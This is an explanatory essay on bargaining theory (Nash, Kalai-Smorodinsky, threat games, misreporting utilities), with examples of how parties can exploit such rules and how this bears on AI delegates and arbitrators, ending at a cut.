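# Bargaining rules that reward intransigence and what that means for AI mediators

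## The bargaining problem and four ways of refusing to give ground

A bargaining problem arises when two parties could both gain from an agreement but want different agreements, as when employers and unions negotiate wages or states negotiate tariffs. Since 1950 economists have analysed such problems with bargaining rules, formulas that take a description of a dispute and return a single settlement. The best-known rules express a reasonable compromise between equally able bargainers, but as a side effect, a party can often get a better settlement by refusing to give ground or seeming to. This matters more in practice now that AI systems bargain on people's behalf and draft decisions in their disputes.

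### A dispute over 100 units

Suppose two former business partners, Ana and Ben, closed their firm with 100,000 dollars left in a joint account. They have 100 units to share, each worth 1,000 dollars. The bank will release the money only if both sign the same instruction for dividing it. If they never do, neither gets anything.

Bargaining theory uses a number, called utility, to measure how much a party values an outcome. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash derived these numbers from each person's choices among lotteries, so that the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Suppose for now that Ana and Ben both have linear utility. An extra unit of money is then worth the same to them however much they already have, so each is indifferent between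 a sure 50 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. This lets us use money in place of utility.

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the two parties could reach by agreement. In this example, those are all pairs of non-negative numbers adding up to 100 or less, including wasteful pairs such as 40 and 40, which leave 20 unclaimed. The Pareto frontier is the part of the set where neither party can gain unless the other loses, which here is the pairs that add up to exactly 100. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get without an agreement, zero and zero, and each party's payoff at that point is its fallback. The surplus is what an agreement adds to their combined payoff, in this case the full 100.

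Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs the consent of both parties, but either can bring about the disagreement point alone. Ana cannot take 60 by herself, but she can make sure that Ben gets nothing. Any split between the extremes is better for both of them than a frozen account, so mutual benefit does not single out one split over another.

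### The Nash solution

Write x₁ and x₂ for the payoffs to Ana and Ben, and d₁ and d₂ for their fallbacks. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement, with neither party below its fallback, that maximizes the product of their gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

If both fallbacks are zero, a 90/10 split gives a product of 900, a 60/40 split gives 2,400, and an even split gives the maximum of 2,500.

Multiplying the gains looks arbitrary, and Nash did not start from it. He started from properties that a solution ought to have and proved that only this rule has all of them. In the form now standard there are four such axioms:

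- Efficiency: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility scale does not change the underlying agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the solution.

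For Ana and Ben, efficiency and symmetry already force an even split. The other two axioms extend this result to asymmetric problems. Scale invariance lets us rescale both utilities in any problem so that the fallbacks are at zero and the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would also be feasible and would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose frontier is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, where efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). Removing the extra options leaves (1, 1) available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it as the solution.

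Because the rule is scale invariant, it involves no comparison between Ana's welfare and Ben's. Nash illustrated his solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter nine goods. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's utility numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This does not mean that Bill did better, because doubling every number on Jack's scale would turn the 5 into a 10 without changing the trade.

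The independence axiom is the one people dispute. Thomson (2022), in *On the Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining*, recalls that Nash expressed misgivings about it in 1953, and that the game theorists Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that the lost options may all have favoured the same party. Suppose Ana and Ben find a clause in their old contract that caps Ben's share at 60. An even split is still available, so the Nash solution does not change. But the most Ben can get has fallen from 100 to 60 while Ana's maximum is the same, and one could reasonably think that this should affect the outcome.

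### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

It does count in the solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived from a different set of axioms. Let m₁ be the most that Ana could get from an agreement that leaves Ben no worse off than his fallback, and m₂ the most that Ben could get on the same terms. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the agreement on the frontier that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

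(x₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

With Ben capped at 60 and Ana able to gain up to 100, the solution gives Ana 62.5 and Ben 37.5. Each gets 62.5% of their largest possible gain.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom. It requires that a party not end up with less when new options open up and the other party's largest possible payoff stays the same. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing among three plans for a new venture. The first is worth 100 to Ana and nothing to Ben, the second is worth nothing to Ana and 100 to Ben, and the third is worth 75 to each. The Nash solution is the third plan. Then a fourth plan turns up, worth 100 to Ana and 70 to Ben. The product of their payoffs is higher under this plan, so the Nash solution moves to it, and Ben loses 5 because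 the range of options has grown. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each would get about 76.9 on average, through a lottery that usually selects the fourth plan and sometimes the second.

Neither complication applies to the original dispute. With zero fallbacks, linear utility and no cap, Ana and Ben could each gain at most 100. Equal fractions of that maximum give them 50 each, as does the Nash product. This even split is a convenient baseline for measuring what a party gains by refusing to give ground, which is any amount it gets above 50.

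### A forecast or a ruling

Kıbrıs describes two ways to read a bargaining solution, and intransigence is rewarded differently under each. In the first, the rule describes where rational bargainers will end up, and is judged by how well it fits real negotiations. In the second, it prescribes a settlement, much as an arbitrator would, and is judged by whether the settlement is a good one. Nash's language fits both readings, since he wrote of what each person "should expect to get" and of "fair bargains".

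Nash's 1950 model could not show whether intransigence helps a bargainer, because its assumptions rule out almost every form of it. The model assumes that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled. Each knows the other's preferences in full, so neither can misrepresent their own. Neither can affect the other's well-being without consent, so the only possible threat is to refuse to sign.

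Models of the negotiation itself do support the forecast reading. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), a second paper from the same year, derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the steps the players go through. Later theorists studied a game in which two people take turns making offers until one of them accepts. As the players become more patient, the outcome of that game approaches the Nash solution. Rasmusen (2020) reaches the even split more simply in *Back to Bargaining Basics*. Each player picks a level of toughness, more toughness always raises the risk that the talks collapse, and the only equilibrium is 50/50.

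If the solution is a forecast, Ana can get more than half only by changing what Ben believes about her or by actually changing the situation he faces. Ben can still refuse to give in, in which case both may get nothing.

A neutral who applies the formula as a ruling, as an arbitrator would, works from what the parties report. Ben may know that Ana has invented her fallback, but that doesn't help him unless he can prove it. The risk of collapse may also restrain Ana less, because Ben cannot walk away from an arbitrator's binding award, even if it favours her. She then risks little by exaggerating, at least until the fallbacks they claim add up to more than there is to share. A mediator can help the parties reach terms but cannot impose them, so Ben can still refuse.

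Another objection to using either formula as a ruling is that both take the fallbacks as given. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which workers in a slump may accept miserable wages because their alternative is starvation. A solution that measures gains from that starting point takes no account of whether it is fair. The essay also describes two holidaymakers on a Greek island. One finds a 100-dollar bill, and the other has the passport they need to change it into euros. The Nash solution is an even split, although both may well feel that the finder deserves more. These cases count against the rule as a standard of justice, but it could still correctly predict what desperate workers will sign.

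### Four moves, and what is merely firm

Intransigence covers four moves, any of which Ana could try on Ben or on a neutral:

- She overstates her fallback if she claims that she would get more without a deal than she really would.
- She makes a threat if she announces an act that would hurt Ben should talks fail, and that she would not choose for its own sake.
- She reports inflexible preferences if she presents herself as less willing to accept a smaller share, or less worried about ending up with nothing, than she is.
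- She makes a commitment if she takes a step that makes it impossible or costly for her to accept less than a stated demand.

An overstated fallback and a falsely inflexible preference are untruths. A threat can be honest, since Ana may fully intend to carry it out, and a commitment works best when it is real. A perfect lie detector would therefore catch an invented fallback but not a sincere threat.

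The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, drew a similar distinction between two kinds of fooling. One buyer lies about his income, which deceives the seller about a fact. Another buyer would pay up to twenty, and the seller knows it, but the buyer declares that he is firmly resolved to pay no more than sixteen. Schelling asked whether a seller who then gives in has been fooled or has been convinced of something true. The case is murky because a declaration of resolve becomes a commitment once going back on it would hurt the speaker, for instance by damaging his reputation for firmness, and an outsider often cannot tell whether that point has come.

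Much hard bargaining is not intransigent. Suppose a litigation fund has offered Ana 30 for her claim on the frozen account if she and Ben cannot agree. When she reports the offer truthfully, she supplies the information that both formulas require, and nobody should expect her to settle for 25. She can probably also prove the offer by producing the fund's letter. Schelling observed that true claims are easier to support than false ones. For example, a reputable doctor can vouch for someone's health, and a firm can document its costs with audited books.

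Schelling distinguished between announcing what one would have reason to do anyway and threatening to do something one would have no incentive to carry out. If Ana tells Ben that she will sell her claim to the fund because the fund pays 30, she is only describing her own incentives, even though Ben may dislike the prospect of facing professional litigators. If she tells him that she will spend 10 of her own money on a lawsuit whose sole purpose is to cost him 30, she is threatening him.

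The formulas give the same result whether a party's firmness is real or pretended. A real fallback of 30 and an invented one both set d₁ to 30 and raise Ana's share by the same amount. How much a rule rewards false claims in practice therefore depends a good deal on who supplies the numbers and who can check them.

### Three roles for AI

AI can act as a delegate, an agent that bargains for one party. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), agents running its Claude models traded personal belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without human intervention once trading began. AI can also serve as the neutral party, either mediator or arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), announced an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued on documents alone. It drafts awards, which human arbitrators review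 and can revise. Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the launch to 3 November 2025 and notes that both parties must opt in. The remaining role is aggregator, a system that turns many people's stated preferences into one decision or policy, such as a single set of rules for how a chatbot should treat all its users.

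## What each side gets if talks fail: fallbacks and threats

Both formulas measure each side's gains from its fallback, so Ana can improve her settlement by raising what she would get without a deal or by lowering what Ben would get without one. If both value money linearly, raising her fallback by a dollar helps her as much as lowering his by a dollar.

### The fallback formula

Suppose two parties have a sum M to divide and fallbacks of d₁ and d₂. However they divide it, their two gains add up to the surplus, M − d₁ − d₂. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so the Nash solution gives each party its fallback plus half the surplus. Party 1 receives

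d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2

and party 2 receives (M − d₁ + d₂)/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution comes to the same split. The most that either party could gain is the whole surplus, in a deal that leaves the other with only its fallback, and equal fractions of the same maximum are equal gains.

For the account of 100 units, the formula gives these results:

| Ana's position | Her fallback | Ben's fallback | Surplus | Ana gets | Ben gets |
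|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative, no threat | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Someone offers her 40 for her claim | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| She can cost Ben 40 at no cost to herself | 0 | −40 | 140 | 70 | 30 |
| She can cost Ben 40 at a cost of 10 to herself | −10 | −40 | 150 | 65 | 35 |

Suppose Ana threatens a lawsuit that would win her nothing and cost her 10 in fees. The surplus grows from 100 to 150, although the account holds no more money than before, because an agreement now also saves the two of them 50 in legal costs. The formula splits that saving evenly, even though Ana is the one who threatened to sue.

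Ana gains half a unit for each unit of harm she threatens to do to Ben, and loses half a unit for each unit she would lose by carrying out the threat. A threat therefore helps her whenever it would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her. If Ben can threaten her with the same harm, and would lose as much as she would by carrying out his threat, the two threats cancel out and each person gets 50 again.

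The two solutions can give different results when a fallback is negative. The table assumes that Ben could pay Ana out of his own pocket, so under a free threat of 40, the worst deal he would accept gives her 140. If only the money in the account can change hands, the most she can get is 100. The Nash solution still gives her 70, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her only about 58.

### When an outside offer is only a floor

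The formula also depends on what "no agreement" means. The economist Ken Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, distinguishes two meanings. The impasse point is what the parties get while they are still arguing, as during a strike. The exit point is what they get once one of them leaves the talks for good and takes the best alternative elsewhere. Labour economists had traditionally used the exit point as the disagreement point, but Binmore thought this was hard to justify without implausible assumptions about commitment.

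His reason comes from the game in which two people take turns making offers. If the players can also walk out and very little time passes between offers, the outcome is still the Nash solution measured from the impasse point. The exit point only sets a minimum for each player. While Ana and Ben argue, the frozen account gives them both nothing, so the impasse point is zero for each. An outside offer of 40 doesn't change Ana's share, because she can get 50 by staying. An offer of 60 raises her share to 60, whereas the fallback formula would give her 80.

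Falsely claiming an outside offer may therefore gain Ana less against a clear-headed opponent than the formula suggests. It would still work on an arbitrator who treats the offer as her fallback and applies the formula. In Binmore's model, her income during the talks and any harm she can do Ben while they continue matter more than an outside offer.

### Nash's variable-threat game

So far only Ana has made a threat. In 1953 Nash published an extended treatment of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* in which both sides choose one. The economist Elon Kohlberg and the mathematician Abraham Neyman explain the version in which the parties can pay each other money. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe it, the game runs as follows:

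1. Each party declares what it will do if talks fail.
2. The two declared acts together fix the disagreement point.
3. The parties choose the joint plan with the largest total payoff, s, and share the gain over the disagreement point equally.

Both parties know about the last step when they choose their threats. Party 1 will end up with s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, and party 2 with s/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2. The total s does not depend on the threats, so party 1 can affect her payoff only through the difference d₁ − d₂. She picks the threat that makes it as large as possible, and her opponent picks the one that makes it as small as possible. Each is therefore trying to do well relative to the other if talks fail, rather than to get a high payoff.

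This turns the choice of threats into a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minmax theorem guarantees that such a game has a value, δ. Party 1 can ensure that the difference is at least δ on average, and party 2 can ensure that it is no more than δ on average. The settlement gives party 1 s/2 + δ/2 and party 2 s/2 − δ/2.

Suppose Ana can file the lawsuit that costs her 10 and Ben 40. Ben can answer with a complaint to her professional body, which would cost him 5 and her 25. Their fallbacks are then as follows, with Ana's first:

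| | Ben does nothing | Ben files the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does nothing | 0, 0 (difference 0) | −25, −5 (difference −20) |
| Ana sues | −10, −40 (difference 30) | −35, −45 (difference 10) |

Ana threatens to sue because suing raises the difference by 30 whatever Ben does. Ben threatens to complain, which lowers it by 20 whatever Ana does. So δ is 10, and they settle at 55 and 45. The threats shift only 5 units from one to the other, but if talks broke down and both carried them out, Ana and Ben would lose 80 between them.

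An advantage in threats can be hard to see. An earlier working paper with the same title (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) contains a game in which two players each have two options. If the first player picks her first option, the payoffs are either 2 for her and 1 for him or −1 for her and −2 for him, depending on his choice. If she picks her second, they are either −2 and −1 or 1 and 2. The possible payoffs are symmetric between the players, and each player can guarantee an average of zero. But her first option always leaves her 1 ahead of him, so δ is 1, and the largest possible total, 3, is split into 2 for her and 1 for him.

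Kohlberg and Neyman extend the method to any number of parties, which lets them calculate how much what they call spoilers would get. One example is a small lender who obstructs a restructuring that all the other lenders want. In another, a regulator can approve or block a large number of equally valuable projects, all at once. The regulator has no stake in the projects, yet the solution gives it a quarter of everything they produce. Two regulators get about 42% between them if both must approve, and about 8% if either can approve alone.

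Penalties shrink these sums quickly. Suppose a regulator who blocks the projects for no good reason can expect a punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output. According to Kohlberg and Neyman, this multiplies the regulator's share by (1 − c)². A punishment equal to half the lost output would cut the share from 25% to about 6%.

### The cooperative-competitive value

The modern form of Nash's result is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, derive it by splitting any two-person game with money payments into two simpler games. If a cell of the payoff table gives a to the first player and b to the second, the competitive game gives them (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2 respectively, and the cooperative game gives each of them (a + b)/2. Each player's CoCo value is the payoff they can guarantee in the competitive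 game plus the highest payoff available in the cooperative game.

Their example has two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1 dollar. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first earns 300 dollars and the second earns 100. They could earn 680 together if the first went to the beach and the second went to the airport. The competitive game is worth 100 to her and −100 to him, and the cooperative game is worth 340 to each. Adding these gives a CoCo value of 440 for her and 240 for him. To reach that split, she earns 600 at the beach and pays him 160 to go to the airport.

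The second vendor's "threat" here is to turn up at the beach, which he would do anyway because it earns him 100 instead of 80. He is no more a bully than Ana is when she mentions a real offer. But the calculation would count the power to set fire to the other vendor's cart in the same way. A single number for each side's position combines productive alternatives with the power to do damage, and nobody can tell from the settlement how much each contributed.

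This also holds for approaches other than Nash's. Once the parties can pay each other, every improvement on a given pair of threats amounts to giving both the same increase. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that all the major solutions of this kind then coincide, including those designed for arbitration. An arbitrator who adopts one of them bases the award on what each side could do to the other, even if neither makes a threat.

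One of the five axioms behind the value requires that a player never lose from having an additional option. Kalai and Kalai defend it by arguing that an arbitrator should encourage people to reveal what they can do. This is sensible when the new option is a better location for a cart, but it also means that Ana can never lose by finding a new way to hurt Ben, and she will often gain.

### Threats that nobody carries out

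In all these models the parties reach an agreement, so no one sues or complains. The philosopher David Gauthier concluded that the strongest threats are "idle", because people cannot credibly threaten to do what they would not choose to do. Binmore, who quotes the passage, answers that an act can affect an agreement even if it never happens. The agreement that rational bargainers reach depends on what would happen without one. Ben, for example, accepts 35 because refusing would lead to a lawsuit.

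For the same reason, a party in these models can threaten harm without bearing the full cost of carrying it out. The 10 that the lawsuit would cost Ana lowers her share by 5, but she never pays the 10. If talks sometimes collapsed by accident, she would occasionally have to pay it, and a large threat would be less attractive.

A better point in Gauthier's remark is that Ana may not want to sue even if the talks fail. By then, suing would cost her 10 and gain her nothing. If Ben sees this and nothing forces her to sue, he can ignore the threat. Both fallbacks then return to zero, and she gets 50. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that declared threats are binding. Binmore does not accept this assumption without an explanation of what would enforce the threats, because people can announce a commitment without being bound by it.

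Binmore illustrates the point with a game in which Adam makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand to Eve. Eve might declare that she will refuse anything less than half, and if Adam believed her, he would offer half. But once he has made his demand, a purely self-interested Eve accepts even a small amount, because refusing would leave her with nothing. Adam therefore takes nearly everything. Binmore adds that real people turn down very low offers and need not be irrational when they do, because they care about something besides the money. Similarly, if Ana is so furious that she would enjoy suing Ben, her declaration that she will sue is credible, but the lawsuit is then no longer a threat in the sense used here.

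In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, the predicted split depends heavily on whether a threat is credible. One player can go along with a joint project or wreck it, and wrecking it leaves both players with nothing. If she goes along, the other player chooses between giving her 1 and keeping 5, and giving her 2 and keeping 4. Wrecking the project always leaves her worse off, so a standard analysis ignores the possibility and predicts that she gets 1 and he gets 5. If her threat is binding, Nash's solution gives them 3 each. If wrecking the project would leave her with −1 instead of 0, the solution gives her 2.5 and him 3.5. Kohlberg and Neyman think that negotiators cannot ignore such a threat, even though it isn't credible under equilibrium analysis.

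The evidence here is all theoretical, and the conclusions depend on the setting. A threat to do something pointless after a one-off negotiation is weak unless something binds the person who makes it. Threats can be more robust in a continuing relationship. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply Nash's reasoning to two parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. The standard examples in Houba and Bolt's survey of bargaining models are a union that announces a strike and a country that announces a trade war during trade talks. Strikes and trade wars can begin while the parties are still talking. They move the impasse point, and the side that inflicts the harm can still gain from a settlement.

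After an arbitrator issues a binding award, nobody finds out whether Ana would have sued. The arbitrator still has to decide whether to count the lawsuit when setting the award. In the version where the lawsuit costs Ana 10, that decision makes a difference of 15 units to her.

### Should the power to do harm count?

The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He had earlier criticised R. B. Braithwaite's calculation about two musicians who disturb each other when they play. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Playing at once is therefore worse for Luke, and Braithwaite's bargaining solution gave Matthew 26 evenings of playing to Luke's 17. Rawls thought it obvious that Matthew's indifference to noise could not entitle him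 to more evenings.

Rawls later extended the point to political power, wealth and natural talents, in a passage quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025). He was writing about the principles that govern a whole society. One can agree with him about those and still let two business partners bargain from whatever alternatives they honestly have.

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) aims to keep real bargaining and remove only the coercion. It rejects both the threat point as a baseline and the proposal of the economist James Buchanan, who started from what people would end up with if they did not cooperate at all. In Gauthier's view, the starting point must exclude any advantage a person gains by making someone else worse off. He calls this condition the proviso and adapts it from John Locke's theory of property.

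The comparison is with what would have happened without the other person. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, repeats Gauthier's example of someone who dumps waste in a river and harms a neighbour downstream. If that is their only contact, the polluter does not violate the proviso, because he would be just as well off if the neighbour did not exist. Ana's lawsuit is different because she means to profit from the damage it does to Ben. Gauthier's baseline would exclude the lawsuit, reset Ben's fallback to zero and return the split to 50 each. An honest outside offer that does Ben no harm could still count. A later section examines other rules that ignore threats without relying on Gauthier's theory of morality.

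Gauthier had practical reasons as well as moral ones. Buchanan had imagined two people who each find some of a scarce good and can put effort into raiding the other's share or defending their own. Both would gain from a truce. But if they measure those gains against what each held after the raiding, the better raider permanently gets part of the other's share in return for no longer raiding. According to Torek, Gauthier replies that the victim has no reason to keep giving up goods, because a return to raiding would hurt both of them, and that doing so would invite others to start raiding to have something to bargain with.

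Threats can waste resources even if nobody carries them out, because people invest in the means to make them. The philosopher Robert Koons (1994) gives a numerical example in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. Suppose two people get 3 each if neither invests in raiding and 2 each if both do. If the agreement takes raiding power into account, a person who invests alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by investing, regardless of what the other does, so both invest and end up with 2. If the agreement ignores raiding power, neither gains by investing in it, and both stay at 3.

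Koons does not think this settles the matter in Gauthier's favour. An agreement lasts only if people would rather stay in than leave, and what they would get by leaving depends on the power they really have. A baseline that leaves out real power may therefore give the strong no reason to take part. Koons also points out that the waste could be avoided with a hypothetical baseline, which would reflect people's natural strengths but ignore whatever they have spent on weapons, so that nobody would gain by arming.

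The need to keep the strong on board justifies counting what they could gain on their own, but not what they could destroy. Suppose Ana could get 70 units without Ben's consent, by some dishonest means. A settlement that gives her 50 would not keep her in the talks, and a mediator who wants a deal has to take that into account. But if all she can do is give up 10 units to make Ben lose 40, she ends up with −10 by walking away, and an even split leaves her 60 better off than that. She then has every reason to accept an agreement that gives her nothing extra for her threat.

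Gauthier also expected fair-minded people to protect themselves by refusing any deal that gives them less than a fair share, so that bullies would run out of partners. Koons discusses an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman that each refusal hurts the person who refuses and does almost nothing to reduce the number of bullies. Everyone would be better off if everyone refused, but each person does better by accepting the unfair deal and relying on others to hold out. Koons suggests that people should also refuse to deal with those who give in to bullies. This would make fairness stable once nearly everyone behaved that way, but it does not explain how a society would reach that point.

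Applying the proviso also requires a prior judgement about what belongs to whom. In Buchanan's imagined world, goods fall on people, and Gauthier assumes that each person may keep what lands on them. Torek asks why it should matter whom a good happened to hit. If that person had not been there, it would have fallen on the ground for anyone to take, so by Gauthier's own test, taking it is not an advantage gained at that person's expense. An arbitrator would face the same difficulty with Ana's lawsuit. If she has a good claim against Ben, what she can expect to win in court is part of her honest fallback. If she does not, the suit is a threat. The arbitrator must therefore form a view on the merits of the case before choosing which number to put into the formula. Any system that combines the values of many people has to make a similar choice of default.

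## Reporting preferences as less flexible than they are

Even after an arbitrator has settled what Ana and Ben would each get without a deal, both formulas still depend on their utilities, which are much harder to verify than a written offer from a litigation fund. If we no longer assume that both partners have linear utility, how much each gets depends on their attitudes to risk, both actual and claimed.

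### Why caution costs a bargainer

Suppose Ana's utility is still linear but Ben's is the square root of his share. Ben gets a utility of 5 from 25 units and 10 from 100 units, so the first 25 are worth as much to him as the next 75. He is indifferent between a sure 25 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing, while Ana would need a sure 50 to give up the toss. A utility curve that flattens like Ben's is concave, and people with concave utility are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

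If y is Ben's share, the Nash solution maximizes (100 − y) × √y, which gives him 33.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their highest possible utility, so (100 − y)/100 = √y/10, and Ben gets 38.2. If he tells the arbitrator that his utility is linear, he gets 50 under either rule. Kıbrıs derives the same figures for the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff.

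Caution reduces a bargainer's share under the Nash solution, which is the split at which both parties would accept the same risk of ending up with nothing for the chance of one more unit. At an even split, Ana would accept a risk of about 2%, because 51 is about 2% better than 50 for her. Ben would accept only about 1%, because the extra unit adds only about 1% to his utility. The Nash solution therefore gives Ana 66.7 and Ben 33.3, where each would accept a risk of about 1.5%.

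In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result that, under both rules, a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse, as long as the bargaining is over sure outcomes. Kıbrıs notes in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) that later work extended this result to more than two parties.

Both solutions are scale invariant, so only the shape of the utility curve matters, and Ana gains nothing by claiming that every unit means twice as much to her as it does to Ben. The egalitarian rule, which gives both parties equal gains in utility, would cut her share to 33.3 for the same claim, so under that rule a party benefits from seeming hard to please. A rule that maximized the sum of utilities would give her everything, which is why exaggerated feedback is a concern for AI systems trained on many people's ratings.

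### When both sides misreport

Ana can misreport too. If each of them can claim either linear or square-root utility, the Nash solution gives these shares, with Ana's first:

| | Ben reports linear | Ben reports square root |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports linear | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 |
| Ana reports square root | 33.3, 66.7 | 50, 50 |

Whatever Ben reports, Ana gets more by reporting linear utility, and the same is true for Ben. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same pattern, with 61.8 and 38.2 as the unequal shares. Crawford and Varian (1979) showed in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that when two people divide a single good by the Nash solution and can only report risk-averse or linear utility, the linear report is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the other person reports. Both therefore claim to be indifferent to risk and split the good equally.

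Ben's lie does less harm than it first appears to. It raises his share from 33.3 to 50, which many people would think was fairer anyway. Concave utility often reflects need, since the first few thousand dollars matter most to someone who has little. A rule that gives such a person less is hard to defend in arbitration, and it stops having that effect when both parties lie. The arbitrator could get the same result by not asking about risk. The parties also still divide the whole account, so no money is wasted.

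Ben can also protect himself without knowing anything about Ana, by reporting linear utility. Under the Nash solution, each party always gets at least half of the highest utility on the scale it reported. Sobel applied this property to misreporting, and Gómez (2003) later used it in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. With linear utility, half the utility is half the money, so Ben can be sure of 50. He has no equally safe reply if Ana invents a fallback.

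People who answer honestly lose out when the other side does not. If Ana and Ben both have square-root utility and both admit it, they get 50 each. If only Ana hides it, she gets 66.7. She gains the extra 16.7 units because she understands the formula and Ben does not, or because he is unwilling to lie.

The reassuring result also depends on people reporting only risk-averse preferences. Gómez thinks an arbitrator could reasonably require this, but sees no reason why people bargaining directly should limit their lies this way, since they could claim to enjoy gambling. In his version of the game, a coin toss decides who gets everything if the two reports are too greedy to be compatible. There is then no longer a dominant report, and any division that both people like at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium. If Ana's true utility is linear and Ben's is the square root, Ben could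 end up with anything from 25 to 50.

Whoever reports first has an advantage in this game, because the report can work as a commitment. Suppose Ana can commit to the claim that she would need a guaranteed 75 to give up a coin toss for the whole account. The Nash solution must then give her at least 75, and Ben's best reply leaves him with 25, which he likes as much as the toss.

### Dividing more than one thing

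With a single good, everyone knows that each side wants more of it. When there are several goods, people can also lie about which ones they want. Suppose Ana and Ben's firm left 100 kilos each of coffee and tea, and neither partner gets any without an agreement. Ana values a kilo of coffee three times as much as a kilo of tea, and Ben values a kilo of tea three times as much as a kilo of coffee. Both have linear utility. If they report honestly, the Nash solution gives Ana all the coffee and Ben all the tea.

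Now suppose Ana claims that tea is worth twice as much to her as coffee, while Ben stays honest. She still gets all the coffee, because Ben's reported preference for tea is even stronger than hers. But on her reported scale the coffee alone is a poor settlement, so the Nash solution adds 25 kilos of tea. Ana is using a familiar negotiating trick, in which she pretends to care about the thing Ben wants so that he has to compensate her for giving most of it up.

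She needs to know something about Ben's preferences for this to work. If he secretly preferred coffee, her lie could leave her with a lot of tea. No single report is best against every opponent, so the simple conclusion for one good does not carry over.

In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied bargaining in which both sides can misreport their preferences, under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. He compared this misreporting game with a market in which both people have the same budget, prices adjust until everything sells, and nobody can buy more of a good than there is. He proved that any outcome of this market, calculated from people's true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game.

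In the example, coffee and tea would have the same price, so Ana would buy the coffee and Ben the tea. They can reach this outcome in the misreporting game if both falsely say that they value coffee and tea equally. Each report then sets the prices the other person faces. At the prices Ben's report implies, Ana can get only bundles worth at most half the total stock, and the coffee is the best of these for her. The same is true for Ben and the tea, so neither gains by changing their report.

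Here the two lies produce the same settlement as honest reports would. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, note that the equal-budget market and maximizing the product of utilities always give the same allocation when people's true utilities add up across divisible goods. With concave utilities the two allocations can differ, as they did for the single account.

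Sobel's theorem shows that good outcomes are possible when both sides lie, but it does not guarantee them. Kıbrıs warns that misreporting can lead to settlements that both parties would want to change. When two people exchange private goods, the equilibria in which both report linear utilities match the market outcome, so a planner could improve outcomes by accepting only linear reports. This restriction can fail when the parties are deciding how much of a shared good to pay for. Kıbrıs gives an example in which both report linear utilities and the result is still inefficient.

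Aziz and Brown prove that people can gain by misreporting under the Nash bargaining rule for assigning items by lottery, even if they can only mark each item as wanted or unwanted. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (Barzanti and Mastroleo, 2018) studies a broad class of procedures that includes the single negotiating text, a draft that a mediator keeps revising, as at the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. It shows that every efficient two-party method in the class is open to manipulation if the parties know each other's preferences. A truthful mechanism, under which nobody gains by misreporting, therefore has to give something up, which a later section discusses.

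### Claiming a high aspiration

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a party can also benefit by overstating the most it could gain, which Kıbrıs calls its aspiration payoff.

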